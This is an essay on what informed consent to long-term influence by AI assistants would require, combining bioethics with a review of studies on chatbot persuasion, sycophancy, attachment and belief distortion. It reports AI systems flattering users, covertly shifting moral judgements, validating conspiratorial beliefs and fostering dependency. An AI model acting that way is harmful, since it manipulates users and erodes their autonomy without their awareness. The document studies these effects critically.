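# What informed consent to long-term influence by an AI system would require

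## What informed consent is, and when influence needs it

Informed consent is permission that a competent person gives freely, knowing and understanding what matters to the decision. The idea comes from medicine, where doctors were once expected to conceal most things from their patients. After the Nazi experiments on human beings, the Nuremberg Code made voluntary consent essential to medical research, and from the 1970s bioethicists based the modern requirement mainly on autonomy, a person's rule over her own life. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent*, Nir Eyal calls it a legitimacy requirement, meaning that without it, a substantial intervention in an adult's body or private sphere is normally impermissible, even if it would benefit her.

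People now take personal problems to AI systems for months, and doing so may change some of them. Long-term influence means a change in a user's beliefs, preferences, values, skills or attachments that builds up or lasts beyond a single conversation, whether or not anyone intended it. Developers cannot tell a new user which changes to expect. Medical ethics was not developed to address whether a user can consent to them anyway.

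Joan, an imaginary user, signs up in January for an assistant with memory, meaning software that stores details from earlier conversations and uses them in later ones. She asks about a quarrel with her sister, then about leaving her job, and by spring she consults it most evenings. In December she has a new job, sees her sister less, and believes she owes her family less than she used to think. When she signed up, she ticked one box. Did that count as consent to whatever influence the assistant had on her over the year?

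### Consent as a waiver

Consent makes it permissible to do something that would otherwise wrong a person. Jacobs (2023), in *Transformative experience and informed consent to psychedelic-assisted psychotherapy*, describes a default perimeter of rights around each person's body, property and life, which consent lets someone cross at one point for one purpose. In examples Jacobs borrows from the legal theorist Heidi Hurd, consent turns "a kidnapping into a Sunday drive" and a trespass into a dinner party.

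A waiver of this kind is narrow because a person consents to an act under some description of it. Agreeing to a treatment described in euphemisms does not commit her to the same treatment described frankly. Joan agreed to personalised help, but it does not follow that she agreed to a year of advice that might weaken her relationship with her sister, even if the help and the advice turn out to be the same thing.

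A waiver also requires something to waive. If nobody wrongs Joan by changing her mind through conversation, then doing so without her consent is not a fault. That possibility deserves serious consideration, but it helps to know first what good consent would contain.

### The five elements, and how each fails

Writers on the subject usually list competence, disclosure, understanding, voluntariness and the act of consent itself.

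Competence is the ability to make the decision in question, and it can come and go. A patient in an acute manic phase may be unable to make a decision about treatment that she could make a month later. Disclosure fails when a surgeon does not tell a Jehovah's Witness that an operation involves a blood transfusion. Understanding can fail even after flawless disclosure. For example, researchers may tell a volunteer that half the participants in a trial will get a placebo, and she may sign up still sure that she will get the drug. Voluntariness fails when a patient agrees to join her doctor's study out of a well-founded fear that refusing would mean worse care.

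The act of consent is the easiest element to overlook. In their chapter *The Concepts of Informed Consent and Competence*, Faden and Beauchamp (1986) imagine a patient who submits to his doctor's plan without giving permission, as a schoolchild submits to the principal's punishment.

Faden and Beauchamp define informed consent as autonomous authorization, meaning an intentional, voluntary act of permission by someone who sufficiently understands what she is permitting. They don't treat the list as a definition, because a physician about to undergo a procedure she knows well can give informed consent with no disclosure. They require substantial understanding and a substantial absence of control by others, and they reject the view that "true" consent is an ideal nobody reaches. A person who authorizes something gives someone else the right to act and takes on some responsibility for what follows,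 and she has to know that she is doing this.

They contrast this with effective consent, which only has to satisfy an institution's rules. Either can exist without the other. In their example, nineteen-year-old Carol decides after long thought to give a kidney to her injured twin, in a state where the age of consent to surgery is twenty-one. She has autonomously authorized the operation but has not given effective consent. Conversely, under a North Carolina statute they cite, a signed form counts as valid if a reasonable person would have understood it, even if the patient did not.

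Institutions drift toward the thin sense because it is easy to check. *Informed Consent* (Beauchamp and Faden, 1995) reports a 1982 survey in which only 26 percent of American physicians connected informed consent with a patient's giving permission or agreeing to treatment. Most seem to have thought it meant giving the patient information. Joan's ticked box may well be effective consent under the rules that apply to it, but it hardly seems to be an autonomous authorization of what happened between her and her sister, since she had not thought of anything like that.

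Faden and Beauchamp confine the term "informed consent" to medicine and research, though they grant that it could extend to any substantially autonomous authorization. Applying it to a chat subscription requires that extension, which needs a justification.

### Why a clinic asks for more than a shop

Jacobs uses two cases to show how little understanding ordinary consent requires. Someone who orders champagne in a club without asking the price has consented to pay for it, and a drunk first-time gambler who puts his savings on one spin of the wheel has consented to lose them. The only function of consent in these settings is to give permission.

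In medicine, informed consent is also meant to help people choose by their own values. Suppose a woman who badly wants children accepts a treatment without realising that it will probably leave her sterile, when other treatments were available. Her signature may protect the hospital, but it hasn't served this second purpose, because she wouldn't have chosen that treatment if she had known the risk.

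Jacobs gives two main reasons for the higher standard, which are that patients waive very important rights and that they know much less than their doctors. Eyal's Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry adds that the permission also differs in how long it lasts. A person who has sold a car cannot take the sale back, but a patient can normally stop an invasive treatment by changing her mind, so medical consent looks more like continuing control than a single transaction. Eyal also quotes the philosopher Gerald Dworkin, who could always move out of a house that his architect got wrong but wrote, "I cannot move from my body." People cannot leave their minds either, so his point also applies to influence on how they think.

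Joan bought her assistant as an ordinary consumer product, then used it for something closer to clinical care. Eyal argues that the case for requiring consent grows as an intervention becomes riskier, more consequential and more bound up with contested values, and as the practitioner has more conflicts of interest and less supervision. Advice about family duty plainly involves such values, and a company that profits from Joan's subscription has at least a potential conflict of interest. The risk is less clear because any single answer is minor, and a nurse drawing blood doesn't need to explain the dangers of a needle prick. Asking Joan to sign a consent form every evening would be absurd, but the box she ticked in January may not have been enough.

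Joan would have needed the material information, meaning information that bears on whether she would agree. Jacobs contrasts the gauge of a needle, which is immaterial to nearly everyone, with a risk of infertility. Courts have used three tests of materiality: what professionals customarily mention, what a reasonable person would find pertinent, and what this individual would find pertinent given her own idea of a good life. Beauchamp and Faden use the reasonable-patient standard to define material risks.

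The choice of test matters for Joan. A reasonable user might not care that people who talk to an assistant every night may turn to their relatives less, but Joan would care if she had once moved across the country to live near her sister. The individual test fits the second job of consent, but it is the hardest for a company to apply at sign-up, when it knows nothing about her. The facts needed to tailor a disclosure to her accumulate in the assistant's memory only after she has agreed. Listing every conceivable effect for everyone would not solve the problem, because long forms are hard to understand.

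### Whether ordinary influence needs consent

Most influence on a person's mind does not require permission. A friend can talk Joan out of a bad marriage, or a novel can make her ashamed of a joke she used to tell, without her formal consent. Governments run health campaigns and use "nudges", small changes to how options are presented, while disclosing very little, and most people seem to find this legitimate.

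Douglas and Forsberg (2021), in *Three Rationales for a Legal Right to Mental Integrity*, compare minds with bodies to explain why some influence may not infringe a right to mental integrity. An effect can be too slight to count, as when someone waves a hand near another person's arm and stirs the hairs on it, which is not an assault. The means also matter. Telling a story so disgusting that the listener retches does not violate his body, but spiking his drink to get the same result would. Similarly, they doubt that a persuasive argument would infringe a right to mental integrity, even if it changes a mind a great deal.

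On the other side, they describe a barista who slips a mild antidepressant into a gloomy customer's coffee. This seems worse than slipping asthma medicine to a wheezy customer, although the two drugs intrude on the body about equally. A natural explanation is that the barista has also interfered with the customer's mind. Hypnotising someone against her will seems clearly wrong even though it involves no touching. They place two cases in between: a cafeteria that displays healthy food at eye level and an endless news feed. Either might count as interference, and they leave open where the boundary lies.

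*The Right to Mental Autonomy* argues that people have a right to form their attitudes in light of reasons. On that account, only influence that engages a person's rational faculties is fully permissible, which rules out advertising that gives no reasons. *Neurorights in question* objects to broad definitions in general because they make violations appear everywhere, which trivialises the serious ones. The same objection applies to a right this wide, since even a friend's raised eyebrow can change someone's mind without giving a reason.

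There is a good case for treating AI assistants like any other source of advice. Suppose Joan asks an assistant whether to leave her job, reads the considerations on each side and makes up her mind. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) classes rational persuasion as generally unproblematic, unless it does harm, because it respects the person as a competent reasoner. Joan could have found much the same advice in a book, which would also have come from a company trying to make money.

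Those who think that the assistant is different point to several features, and some carry more weight than others.

Unequal knowledge is a major reason influence needs consent. Berzuk, Corcoran and colleagues (2025), in *Knowledge Isn't Power*, note that people in conversation expect to be similarly vulnerable, each able to read and affect the other. A social robot can draw on large stores of data without showing it, and a person cannot influence it in return. They add that some human responses to lifelike behaviour may be too deep-seated to switch off, even in people who know exactly what they are dealing with. Part of their argument depends on a robot's physical presence and does not apply to text on a phone, but the gap in knowledge applies there in full. By December the company's servers hold Joan's account of her family, her work and her bad nights, while she knows next to nothing about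 how the system arrives at its replies. Medicine asks more of consent partly because of gaps like this.

Personalisation lets an AI system use that gap. *Artificial Influence* (2023) predicts that AI systems will gain persuasive power from ongoing relationships with their users and deliver personalised persuasion at scale. A paperback gives every reader the same argument, whereas an assistant with memory can produce the one that works on Joan. Close friends can do this too, but a friend who used what Joan had confided to steer her would be manipulating her, and she would be right to resent it.

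The number of people a chatbot influences is a weaker reason to require consent than it seems, because influencing a million other users does not make the wrong to Joan any greater. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) warns that even subtle effects could add up across the billions of people who rely on chatbots. That possibility gives regulators a reason to care, even if every user has consented.

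The same paper raises the concern that companies will build such systems for profit first and the user's wellbeing second. Shops also put profit first, but Joan recognizes a sales clerk's praise of a coat as a sales pitch, while she takes what the assistant tells her about her sister as advice. A company that earns more when users come back may have a reason to tolerate sycophancy, an AI system's tendency to agree with or flatter its user, and Joan can't easily allow for that when she weighs the assistant's advice.

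The influence can go unnoticed, which is probably what matters most for consent. Friends don't need each other's formal consent, partly because people know roughly how their friends affect them and can argue back or stop calling. This amounts to a loose, ongoing permission, which depends on noticing the influence. If Joan cannot tell that her sense of duty is shifting, she won't know there is anything to object to.

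So the comparison with a friend covers part of what the assistant does. Joan didn't need a consent form when the assistant gave her a reason and she judged it. But when it influenced her through well-aimed flattery, or too slowly for her to notice, the comparison counts against the company, because a friend who did that would owe her an explanation.

On the question of size, *Constructive Alignment* (2026) accepts that preference change is natural but objects to large or rapid shifts driven mainly by a system. It proposes comparing the path that a person's preferences follow under the system's policy, π, with the path under a baseline policy, π₀, and limiting how far and how fast the two may diverge. If preferences are represented as probability distributions over actions, standard statistical distances can measure the divergence. Establishing the baseline is the hard part, because nobody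 can observe how Joan's preferences would have developed if she had never signed up.

### Side effects, and what the box covered

Nobody intended to change Joan. *Constructive Alignment* distinguishes intended influence from influence that is a by-product of optimization. For example, a recommender system tuned for immediate enjoyment can serve shorter and shorter clips until its users lose patience with long ones. *The Ethics of Generative AI* (2025) also describes influence with no identifiable human intention behind it.

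Medicine suggests that influence can require consent even when nobody planned it. Doctors don't intend a drug's side effects, but they disclose them because a risk such as infertility is material to the patient's decision whether or not anyone wanted it. Intention affects blame, but it can also be material itself. If the company had tuned the assistant to keep Joan subscribed, she would want to know that, even if the tuning had failed.

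The box Joan ticked was most likely about data. Under the European Union's data protection law, the GDPR, consent to the processing of personal data must be "freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous", and the person can withdraw it. Pistilli and Trevelin (2025), in *Can AI be Consentful?*, argue that generative AI makes even this standard hard to meet, because people can agree to a first use of their data without being able to foresee what a system will later make from it, as when a voice actor's audiobook recordings are used to produce a political endorsement. Joan's problem instead concerns how the system's output affects her. Even if the company listed every stored note and let her delete any of them, she would not learn what a year of advice might do to her.

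Hine (2021), in *Informed Digital Consent for Use of AI Systems*, finds the same omission in the privacy centres of Facebook and other platforms, which cover data protection but not effects on the user's autonomy. Hine wants platforms to ask directly for consent to AI influence, and says that agreeing to use a service with a known risk "does not imply consent to those negative effects".

That seems too strong as a general rule. On Faden and Beauchamp's account, a person who authorizes something takes on at least part of the responsibility for how it turns out, as long as the other party acts with care. A patient who knowingly accepted a small risk of nerve damage cannot complain that she never consented if the damage occurs. But Hine's point still supports a duty that continues after the user ticks the consent box. Hine argues that a platform that detects a user's views becoming more polarised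 should alert the user and invite a new decision. A company that stores every conversation could notice by June that Joan has stopped mentioning anyone else she talks to.

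## What is known about the long-term effects of AI systems on their users

Research on the long-term effects of AI systems on their users is young, and most experiments last between a few days and four weeks. One research group followed chatbot users for about a year, but it only observed them, so nobody can say whether the chatbot caused the changes it recorded. A company therefore could not yet tell users with confidence what a year of AI advice might do to them.

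A company writing such a notice would first need a list of things that might happen. Mitchell, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Long-term Measurements*, offer one. They count an effect as longitudinal if it gets stronger, or only appears, as someone keeps using the system, and they sort ten of these effects into four groups:

- socio-affective effects: emotional attachment to the system, and reliance on it that crowds out other people
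- cognitive effects: losing skills through lack of practice, and trusting the system more than it deserves
- epistemic effects: delusions that a flattering chatbot reinforces, political or moral views that converge across users, persuasion spread thinly over many sessions, and drift in a person's goals and values
- clinical effects: mental illness that the system causes or worsens, and compulsive use

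Any of these effects can be missed in a single conversation. Mitchell and colleagues imagine a user who shows signs of mental distress ten times. Ten times in one sitting may be curiosity, but once a week for ten weeks may point to something more serious. The taxonomy is a guide to what to look for, and the evidence for its entries varies a lot. The evidence for lost skills, for example, includes a study of people using satellite navigation.

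### Moral judgements and other beliefs

*Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* reports the most direct test of whether a chatbot can shift a moral belief, such as Joan's new belief that she owes her family less. The researchers asked 53 young adults at the University of Hong Kong to rate, on a nine-point scale, how immoral certain acts were, such as a manager promoting a relative who did her job badly. Each participant then discussed four of the acts with a chatbot instructed to change the rating, and four with a chatbot that avoided moral questions. The first chatbot argued for leniency if the participant had rated an act above the middle of the scale, and for strictness if the rating was below the middle.

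Forty-seven participants came back 14 to 16 days later. For the acts they had judged harshly, their average rating was 7.48 before the conversation, 6.98 just after it, and 6.81 at the follow-up. Twenty-six of them had also judged at least one act mildly, and their average rating for those acts rose from 3.19 to 4.44 and then to 4.67. Ratings of the acts in the neutral conversations barely changed. The paper describes the effect as growing over the two weeks, but the change between the second and third measurements was not statistically significant, so the evidence that the effect lasted is stronger than the evidence that it grew.

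The sample is small. People who give an extreme rating also tend to give one closer to the middle when they rate the same thing again, even if nobody has talked to them in between. Because the chatbot always pushed toward the middle, this drift could be mistaken for persuasion. The paper reports extra analyses that ruled this out, which is reassuring, but the neutral conversations don't provide much of a check because the acts in them started near the middle on average. The chatbot's effect on how much punishment people wanted was also inconsistent, so it is unclear whether participants would have treated anyone differently.

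Because participants found the two chatbots about equally likeable and convincing, the researchers also concluded that participants were unaware of the persuasion. But someone can notice that a chatbot is arguing for a position and still like it as much as another.

Glickman and Sharot (2024), in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, have better evidence that people gradually absorb a system's bias, although the task was trivial. In one experiment, participants saw twelve faces for half a second and said whether the average expression was more sad or more happy. They then saw the answer of an AI system biased toward "sad". Before any contact with the system, participants answered "sad" 49.9 percent of the time, which was almost exactly right. By the last block of trials, they did so 61.4 percent of the time. They gave these answers before seeing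 the system's answer for that set of faces, so they had learned the bias and weren't just deferring.

People who instead saw other people's answers did not become more biased in this way. Across all the experiments, which had 1,401 participants, people were often unaware of how much the AI had affected them. An accurate system improved their judgement.

A developer could therefore tell Joan that a chatbot instructed to change people's moral judgements can probably do so for at least two weeks, and that people can pick up a system's bias without noticing how much it has affected them. But the developer could not tell her from either experiment whether an ordinary assistant without such instructions will change her views on family duty, or in which direction.

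### Advice and other people

Joan also sees her sister less. *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) reports the trial closest to her situation. The researchers randomly assigned a census-representative sample of 1,364 Americans to an AI that affirmed their views, one that stayed neutral, one that challenged them, or no AI. For three weeks, those with an AI talked to it every other day about topics such as relationships, careers and personal habits.

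People who used the sycophantic AI rated their satisfaction with real-world social interactions at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 for people who used the neutral one. They were still a little more inclined to take a personal problem to friends and family than to the AI, but the gap was 0.37 points smaller than in the neutral group. They felt almost as well understood by the AI as by the people in their lives, which seems to explain part of their lower satisfaction.

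The sycophantic AI did not reduce the time participants spent with other people, and it had no detectable effect on their intellectual humility. In a separate experiment with 1,099 people, Ibrahim and colleagues tested whether a flattering chatbot takes the user's side in a quarrel and makes the other person look worse. They found no increase in blame after one conversation. The evidence suggests that an agreeable assistant might make Joan enjoy her sister's company slightly less, though this comes from a measure the researchers had registered in advance as exploratory. It doesn't show that the assistant would drive her away from her sister.

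Their AI systems kept no memory of earlier conversations, whereas Joan's assistant does. *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026) tested what memory adds, though only over five days. Each day, 992 participants spent 15 to 20 minutes getting advice about their relationships from a chatbot. One group's chatbot received summaries of the earlier conversations, a second group's received a profile from an intake survey, and a third group's had no information about them.

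Personalisation made no difference on most measures. Participants felt closer to the chatbot with each session, thought it more competent and became more willing to take its advice, whether or not it knew anything about them. Personalisation didn't make them accept more of the AI's impossible suggestions or regret what they had shared. However, the number of personal details in users' messages grew faster with the chatbot that had memory. Those users may not have noticed, since they didn't describe their conversations as any more intimate than the others did.

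After the five days, participants in the memory group and the unpersonalised group also felt less comfortable asking acquaintances, friends and experts for advice than before. The survey group showed no such drop for friends and experts. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that a chatbot working from a file feels more like a machine, so people don't treat it as a substitute for a human adviser, but that is a guess. A more basic problem is that every participant used a chatbot, so the drop may have had another cause. Five days of thinking about difficult relationships might make anyone a bit warier of asking friends for help.

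Still, the finding on memory is evidence against the common worry that an assistant's knowledge of its user gives it strong influence by itself. If it did, some sign of that would probably have appeared. But five days of notes are much less than a year of them, and nobody had told these chatbots to use the notes to influence anyone.

### Attachment and well-being

Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, ran one of the largest trials of repeated use. They adjusted a model's internal activity to make it warmer or colder. At the warmest setting the chatbot joked, claimed to have feelings and took a friendly interest in the user, while at the coldest it was distant and formal. They assigned 2,028 British adults to different settings, and each person talked to the chatbot for five to ten minutes every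 weekday for four weeks. Some discussed emotional and personal matters and others discussed government policy. A separate group of 1,506 people had one conversation and answered questions a month later.

The warm chatbots were initially 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale, but the gap had shrunk to 4 points by the twentieth session. Attachment grew over the same period. Users of the warm chatbots reported more sadness when conversations ended than users of the cold ones, by about 6 points on average, and this sadness increased over the month, mainly in the last week, when they were about to lose access. They also became more eager to seek AI companionship in future. Moderate warmth produced more attachment than extreme warmth, and when the researchers scored 100 commercial and open models, the typical 2025 release came closest to that moderate setting.

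Kirk and colleagues then looked at individual participants and classed 23 percent as showing signs of dependency, meaning that over the month they wanted the chatbot more while liking it less. They expressed the risk as the number needed to harm, a medical measure of how many people must be exposed for one extra person to be affected. It was 23 for warm chatbots compared with cold ones, or about 4 extra people in every 100. For a warm chatbot combined with emotional topics, which is roughly what Joan has, it was 11, or about 9 extra people in every 100.

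A disclosure could include a number like this, which hardly any other study offers. It needs careful wording, because "harm" here means a pattern in questionnaire answers over four weeks. Nobody was diagnosed with an addiction, and many people miss things they no longer enjoy.

The same trial found no effect of the chatbot's warmth on well-being. The difference in emotional health between warm and cold chatbots was 0.00 standard deviations (95 percent confidence interval −0.05 to 0.05), and the difference in social health was 0.04 (−0.02 to 0.10). These narrow intervals make a large average effect over four weeks unlikely. People who discussed emotional topics ended the month in slightly worse emotional health than people who discussed policy, by 0.06 standard deviations. A comparison with the single-conversation group suggests that the policy conversations helped a little and the emotional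 ones had no effect, but the researchers did not randomly assign people between those two studies. Giving the chatbot memory had no effect on well-being.

In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) report a four-week trial in which 981 people used a chatbot by text, in a neutral voice or in an engaging voice, for personal, non-personal or open-ended conversations. Here too, none of these conditions made a significant difference, on average, to loneliness, socialising with real people, emotional dependence or problematic use. People who chose to use the chatbot more did consistently worse, but they may have used it more because they were already struggling. Everyone in the trial had a chatbot, so the results don't show whether Joan would be better off without one.

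Only Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Living with AI Companions*, followed users for close to the length of Joan's year. They surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, a service on which people chat with invented characters, and reached 439 of them again after an average of twelve months. Heavy users at the start tended to remain so at the end. Those who were still heavily engaged spent less time with other people in person and had lower well-being, even after the researchers adjusted for how they had been doing a year before.

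Early use was only weakly linked to later well-being, through continued use (−0.02 or −0.03 on a standardised scale), and there was no significant direct association. The researchers suggest that chatbot use displaces human company, but they measured in-person contact only in the second survey, at the same time as later chatbot use. The order could therefore be the reverse, since someone whose friends have moved away may turn to a chatbot. Sixty-three percent of the original participants also dropped out, and their later well-being is unknown.

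One of their observations fits Joan quite well. Among the 331 people who were still using chatbots, the number who described some form of companionship rose from 173 to 217 over the year. People may come to use a chatbot for something other than what they signed up for.

### What turns up in ordinary conversations

Experiments study people who talk to a chatbot because a researcher asked them to, so the best source on ordinary use is the companies' own records. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, the companion paper to the trial by Fang and colleagues, covers over 4 million ChatGPT conversations and a survey of more than 4,000 users. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked more directly at the kind of influence that might worry Joan, using 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude from one week in December 2025.

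They call a conversation disempowering to the extent that it leads the user to hold false beliefs, make value judgements that aren't really their own, or act against their values. A transcript rarely reveals someone's true values, so they mostly measured the potential for these effects. Other Claude models rated the conversations on a four-level scale, and over 95 percent of their ratings fell within one level of a human's.

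Severe potential for distorted beliefs appeared in about one in 1,300 conversations (0.076 percent). In most of these, the AI validated what the user already believed, for example that relatives and government agents were conspiring against them. Moderate or severe potential of some kind appeared in about 8 percent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in under 1 percent of those about software. In some conversations, the AI wrote complete romantic messages that the user apparently sent.

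Actual distortion was rarer. The researchers found distorted beliefs in 0.048 percent of conversations and distorted actions in 0.018 percent, including users who had sent a message the AI drafted and later regretted it because it didn't sound like them. They found no confirmed case of distorted value judgements. These figures are probably underestimates, because people who regret taking advice may never come back to say so, and those whose values have shifted may have no regrets.

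The rate per conversation also doesn't show how many users are affected. If 8 percent of relationship conversations carry this potential, most regular users might have one occasionally, or a small group might have them every night. For privacy reasons, Sharma and colleagues examined single transcripts and could not follow anyone from one conversation to the next. If Joan had a hundred relationship conversations in a year and hers were typical, about eight would carry the potential, but the study could not measure whether those eight together would affect her.

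The company also could not rely on users to flag the problem. In a separate set of rated conversations, users gave more approval than average to those with moderate or severe potential. Ibrahim and colleagues found something similar when they let 500 people try three unlabeled AI systems and pick one to continue with. Of these people, 54.6 percent chose the sycophantic system, often because it was the easiest to talk to.

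### Why most of the question is still open

Most trials are probably too short to detect gradual or delayed effects. The trial in *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (Guingrich and Graziano, 2025) lasted 21 days, which is about normal for the field. If Joan's sense of duty shifts a little each month, a three-week trial will probably not detect the change. If the change begins only after she has stopped talking to anyone else about her family, the trial will be over before the change begins.

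Size matters as well, because a trial can easily miss a harm that is rare. Suppose 1,000 people take part and none of them suffers some particular harm, such as a psychotic episode. Let *p* be the true share of users who would suffer it. The chance of seeing no cases among 1,000 people is (1 − *p*) multiplied by itself 1,000 times. The 95 percent upper bound is the value of *p* at which that chance falls to 5 percent:

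(1 − *p*)^1000 = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/1000) ≈ 0.003

If the true rate were above 0.3 percent, a trial of this size would have had a more than 95 percent chance of finding at least one case. Among a billion users, 0.3 percent is three million people. The number actually harmed could be zero, but the trial is too small to distinguish between zero and a number close to three million.

If no participant in a large trial shows a particular effect, the 95% upper confidence bound on the rate of that effect is roughly three divided by the number of participants. To lower the bound to one in 100,000, researchers would need about 300,000 participants and no cases. At that rate, the effect would still occur in 10,000 people among a billion users.

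Even this calculation is optimistic. It assumes that the participants are a random sample of users, that the researchers would recognise the harm, and that it would appear before the trial ended. It also assumes that the chatbot caused any case they found, though many harms happen without it. If 1 percent of people would become depressed during a trial anyway, and the chatbot raised that to 1.3 percent, we would expect about five cases among 500 people who didn't use it and six or seven among 500 who did, a difference too small to distinguish from chance.

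Averages can also conceal effects that are quite common. An average change of zero in well-being could mean that nobody changed, or that 90 percent of users improved by 0.05 standard deviations and 10 percent got worse by 0.45. Joan wants to know which group she would be in. The dependency figures from Kirk and colleagues help somewhat because they are based on how each participant changed over the month, but they don't show which changes the chatbot caused, because nobody can observe the same person over the same month without it.

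Volunteers also differ from ordinary users. A census-representative sample can match the population in age and sex, but not in willingness to talk to a chatbot on a schedule. Akbulut and colleagues needed people who could attend five days in a row, and excluded anyone who missed a session. Someone in a crisis is unlikely to attend every session. Mitchell and colleagues point out that people may also behave differently when they know researchers are logging what they write.

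The chatbots in trials may be safer than the ones people use at home. In a pilot study, Akbulut and colleagues noticed the model escalating the emotional content of some conversations, so they changed its instructions before the main trial. They were right to, but the trial therefore tested a version with a known hazard removed.

Models also change quickly, which makes their long-term effects hard to study. Kirk and colleagues found that successive models had become more relationship-seeking by almost one point a year on a ten-point scale. Their experiment needed a model whose internals they could adjust, so they used one far smaller than the leading systems of the time. Sharma and colleagues saw disempowerment potential rise in the ratings users gave Claude between late 2024 and late 2025, particularly after May 2025, around the time two new models came out. They don't know whether the new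 models caused the rise or whether different people had started giving feedback. A five-year study of the assistant Joan signed up for would provide excellent evidence about that product, but the product would probably have disappeared by the second year.

Companies could fill some of these gaps, because they hold years of conversations that outside researchers can't see. But the records wouldn't explain why something happened, and following individuals through them raises privacy problems. Some researchers instead simulate users with other language models, which harms nobody. Mitchell and colleagues warn, however, that simulated people become less realistic over long periods and are unlikely to exhibit harms missing from the models' training data.

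### What a developer could truthfully say

A month-long trial found no effect of a chatbot's warmth on emotional health. A company could truthfully print that result on its sign-up page, but it would probably mislead new users into thinking the product is safe. An honest notice would include the length of the trial. It would also state that some people became more attached to warm chatbots, that flattering ones may make other people's company slightly less satisfying, and that nobody knows how a year of personal advice affects a person's values.

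That last admission is the most relevant to Joan and the hardest for her to use. Based on the evidence so far, the possible effects divide roughly as follows.

| Status | Effect | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Measured | Shifts in moral judgement after deliberate persuasion | *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*: 53 people, 47 at two weeks |
| Measured | Learning a biased system's bias | Glickman and Sharot: short laboratory tasks |
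| Measured | Slightly lower satisfaction with human company after sycophantic advice | Ibrahim and colleagues: three weeks, exploratory measure |
| Measured | More attachment to warm chatbots, with no average change in well-being | Kirk and colleagues: four weeks |
| Suspected | Less comfort asking other people for advice | Akbulut and colleagues: five days, no group without a chatbot |
| Suspected | Less in-person contact and lower well-being with sustained use | Zhang and colleagues: about a year, observational |
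| Suspected | Distorted beliefs and actions that users regret | Sharma and colleagues: single transcripts |
| Suspected | Loss of skills through lack of practice | Mitchell and colleagues: partly by analogy with other technologies |
| Unexamined | Drift in values over months of ordinary use | The follow-up on moral judgements ended at 16 days |
| Unexamined | Effects on major decisions, such as leaving a job or a partner | The trials measured attitudes and feelings |
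| Unexamined | Whether changes fade when someone stops after months of use | No trial had months of use to follow up |
| Unexamined | The share of users who suffer rare, severe harm | The trials are too small, and the transcripts don't track people |

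## Whether anyone can consent to effects that nobody can describe

In January, nobody could have told Joan what a year of personal advice would do to her values. A simple argument concludes that she couldn't have given informed consent to it:

1. Informed consent requires a person to understand the facts that are material to her decision.
2. The long-term effects of an assistant on its user are material.
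3. Nobody knows what those effects will be.
4. So no user can understand them when she signs up.
5. So no user can give informed consent to them.

Step 2 is hard to deny, since Joan would want to know in advance if she was likely to end the year less close to her sister. Step 3 is too strong as a claim about every effect, because month-long trials have measured a few, but it seems true of slow changes in what a person values. Most of the disagreement is about step 1. The argument works if Joan has to understand the effects themselves, but not if she only has to understand that nobody knows them.

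The argument may also rule out too much. Neither the first volunteers for a new drug nor people getting married can know all the effects of what they're agreeing to. Jacobs fairly answers that spouses aren't professionals with a duty of care toward a vulnerable client. But that answer doesn't cover drug trials, because researchers do have duties to their volunteers. Research regulations also already call for some consent forms to warn of unforeseeable risks.

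### Unknown odds and unknown effects

Doctors who say that a treatment has unknown risks may mean that they don't know how likely a harm is, or that they don't know what the harm would be. *Unexpected Complications of Novel Deep Brain Stimulation Treatments* (Maslen, Cheeran and colleagues, 2017) gives examples of both from deep brain stimulation, which passes a current through electrodes implanted in the brain.

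Some of the risks have known odds. The surgery causes bleeding in 1.3 to 4 percent of patients, and a patient who hears that figure can weigh it against her symptoms. But when surgeons in Oxford tried the treatment on a new part of the brain, some patients began to have seizures. Doctors could describe this risk to other patients, but too few people had been treated to estimate how likely it was. Later, the doctors wanted to give one of these patients a new device and warned her that it might carry risks they couldn't predict at all. Those would be unknown effects, meaning effects that nobody can describe when asking for consent, let alone say how likely they are.

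Joan faces all of these. The closest thing to known odds is the dependency figure from the four-week trial of warm chatbots. She might also become less comfortable asking her friends for advice, but nobody knows how likely that is. A change in her values is close to an unknown effect, because a developer could tell her that her values might change but not which ones or in which direction.

More data would settle the odds of a harm that doctors can already name, but when an effect is unknown, they can only tell the patient that they don't know what it might be.

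### Whether it is enough to know that nobody knows

The main reply to the argument is that Joan can understand that the long-term effects are unknown, and accept that. A company that tells her so has concealed nothing. The consent requirement also rests on her right to run her own life, so it would be odd if it prevented her from accepting the risk.

To test what permission can cover, Jacobs imagines a game that costs $20 to play. The player rolls a die and gets a surprise if it lands on 1, but she doesn't know how many sides the die has or what the surprise is. Playing may be unwise, but Jacobs finds it hard to call the choice non-autonomous.

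Consent to medical treatment requires more understanding than consent to a game, but Jacobs thinks that patients can usually understand enough to authorize psychedelic therapy if their doctors describe the possible changes in outlook and introduce them to former patients. On this view, patients still can't choose by their own values, because they can't weigh an outcome they can't grasp. Consent would then serve only the first of its two purposes, which is to give permission.

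Jacobs also rejects the reply that telling patients about the gap in their knowledge makes them informed. Jacobs argues that patients either must understand the material facts or needn't, and that doctors wouldn't accept such ignorance about any other treatment. This seems too quick, because a doctor who doesn't mention a known risk of infertility is withholding information, which isn't true of a doctor who doesn't mention a risk nobody knows about.

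Still, honesty may not be enough. Dougherty's *Informed Consent, Disclosure, and Understanding* imagines a medic who finds a refugee trapped in a damaged shelter. Moving the refugee carries a 50 percent risk of paralysis. Engineers could make the rescue safe, but there is a 10 percent chance that the shelter will collapse before they arrive and kill the refugee. The two share no language, so the medic mimes moving the refugee, who gives a thumbs-up. The medic has done everything possible, but Dougherty argues that the gesture isn't valid consent, because the refugee doesn't know about the risk of paralysis or the option of waiting. By the same reasoning, a company can't establish that Joan consented just by showing that it told her everything it knew.

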